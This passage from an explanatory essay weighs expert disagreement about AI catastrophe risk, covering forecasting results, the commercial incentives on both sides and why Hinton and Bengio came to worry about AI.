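People who underestimated AI's progress may still be right about its dangers, since a very capable AI could be safe. In the 2022 tournament, the institute found no correlation between accuracy on the first questions and estimates of existential risk. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, its summary of the original results, reports that people who gave higher estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give higher estimates for biological threats and nuclear war. Their estimates may therefore partly reflect a general outlook rather than knowledge of AI.

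By the experts' own reasoning, faster AI progress does raise the risk somewhat. In 2026 the institute's median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 1% if progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. Someone who accepts both figures and gives rapid progress a 25% chance and slow progress a 75% chance should put the overall risk at 2%. If surprising results lead that person to raise the chance of rapid progress to 50%, the overall risk rises only to 3%.

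### Commercial and career incentives

Companies that sell AI would lose money if governments restricted it. In 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch a political fund with more than $100 million to oppose strict regulation of AI. The fund shows what some investors want from politicians, but not what researchers believe.

If commercial interests shaped researchers' opinions, those in industry should be less worried than academics. Field's survey gives mixed results. People in industry were slightly more likely to think the risks overstated, and 36% of them wanted to develop human-level AI as fast as possible, compared with 23% of academics. But they were slightly less likely to say human-level AI is too far away to worry about. Only 18 people from industry took part, so any of these differences could be due to chance.

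Employees may also have kept quiet for financial reasons. Until May 2024, OpenAI pressed departing staff to promise never to criticize the company, and its documents allowed it to cancel their shares if they refused. It dropped the terms after reporters revealed them. The terms covered all criticism, not just warnings about extinction, but people who leave because they think their employer is reckless are the most likely to want to speak.

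LeCun has a commercial interest too. He runs AMI Labs, which is developing an alternative to language models, so he gains if investors believe language models have reached a dead end. But he held the same view before founding it, when he worked for Meta, which was spending heavily on language models. He had also defended neural networks when doing so got his papers rejected.

Skeptics also suspect the other side's motives, but they disagree about what those motives are. Jordan thinks AI companies spread alarm to attract attention and to have an excuse when they miss their financial targets. LeCun calls the same warnings "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". If LeCun is right, executives who express fear are acting against their commercial interest, so they are more likely to mean it.

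### Why Hinton and Bengio changed their minds

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest honor, with LeCun. Both began warning of catastrophe in 2023. They had previously thought it distant, though not impossible. The *New Yorker* quoted Hinton in 2015 as expecting human-level AI "no sooner than 2070". Bengio has written that he used to think it was decades or even centuries away.

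Hinton left Google in May 2023, citing his age as well as the danger of AI. He had been trying to make computers learn more like brains, but had come to suspect that digital systems learn better. The latest language models contained far more knowledge than any person has, with about a hundredth as many connections as a brain. Thousands of copies of a model could also each learn something different and share it immediately. Jordan objects that Hinton wrongly thinks scientists have discovered how the brain works and can reproduce it in silicon. But in 2023 Hinton argued that these systems might work differently from the brain, and better.

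Bengio said that ChatGPT, released in November 2022, persuaded him over the following months that human-level AI could be 5 to 20 years away. He signed the March 2023 pause letter more than a month before Hinton spoke out, so he wasn't following Hinton's public warning. But the two had worked together for years and could have influenced each other in private.

New evidence therefore explains why both men came to expect powerful AI sooner. It explains less well why they thought it would be dangerous, since no AI had tried to seize power. Much of the argument for that danger came from other people, including Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. But Bengio had known the argument for years before he acted on it, so he wasn't simply deferring to a new authority. He has also said he was reluctant to believe his life's work could do harm, and that thinking about his grandson's future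 helped him face the possibility.

LeCun saw the same language models as Hinton and Bengio and did not change his mind, so the evidence was not strong enough to convince every expert. Hinton and Bengio were reacting to much the same models, so their two reversals are only slightly stronger evidence than one would be. Less famous people who become less worried attract little notice. In the institute's 2023 project, six of the 11 worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of those six said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to the danger.
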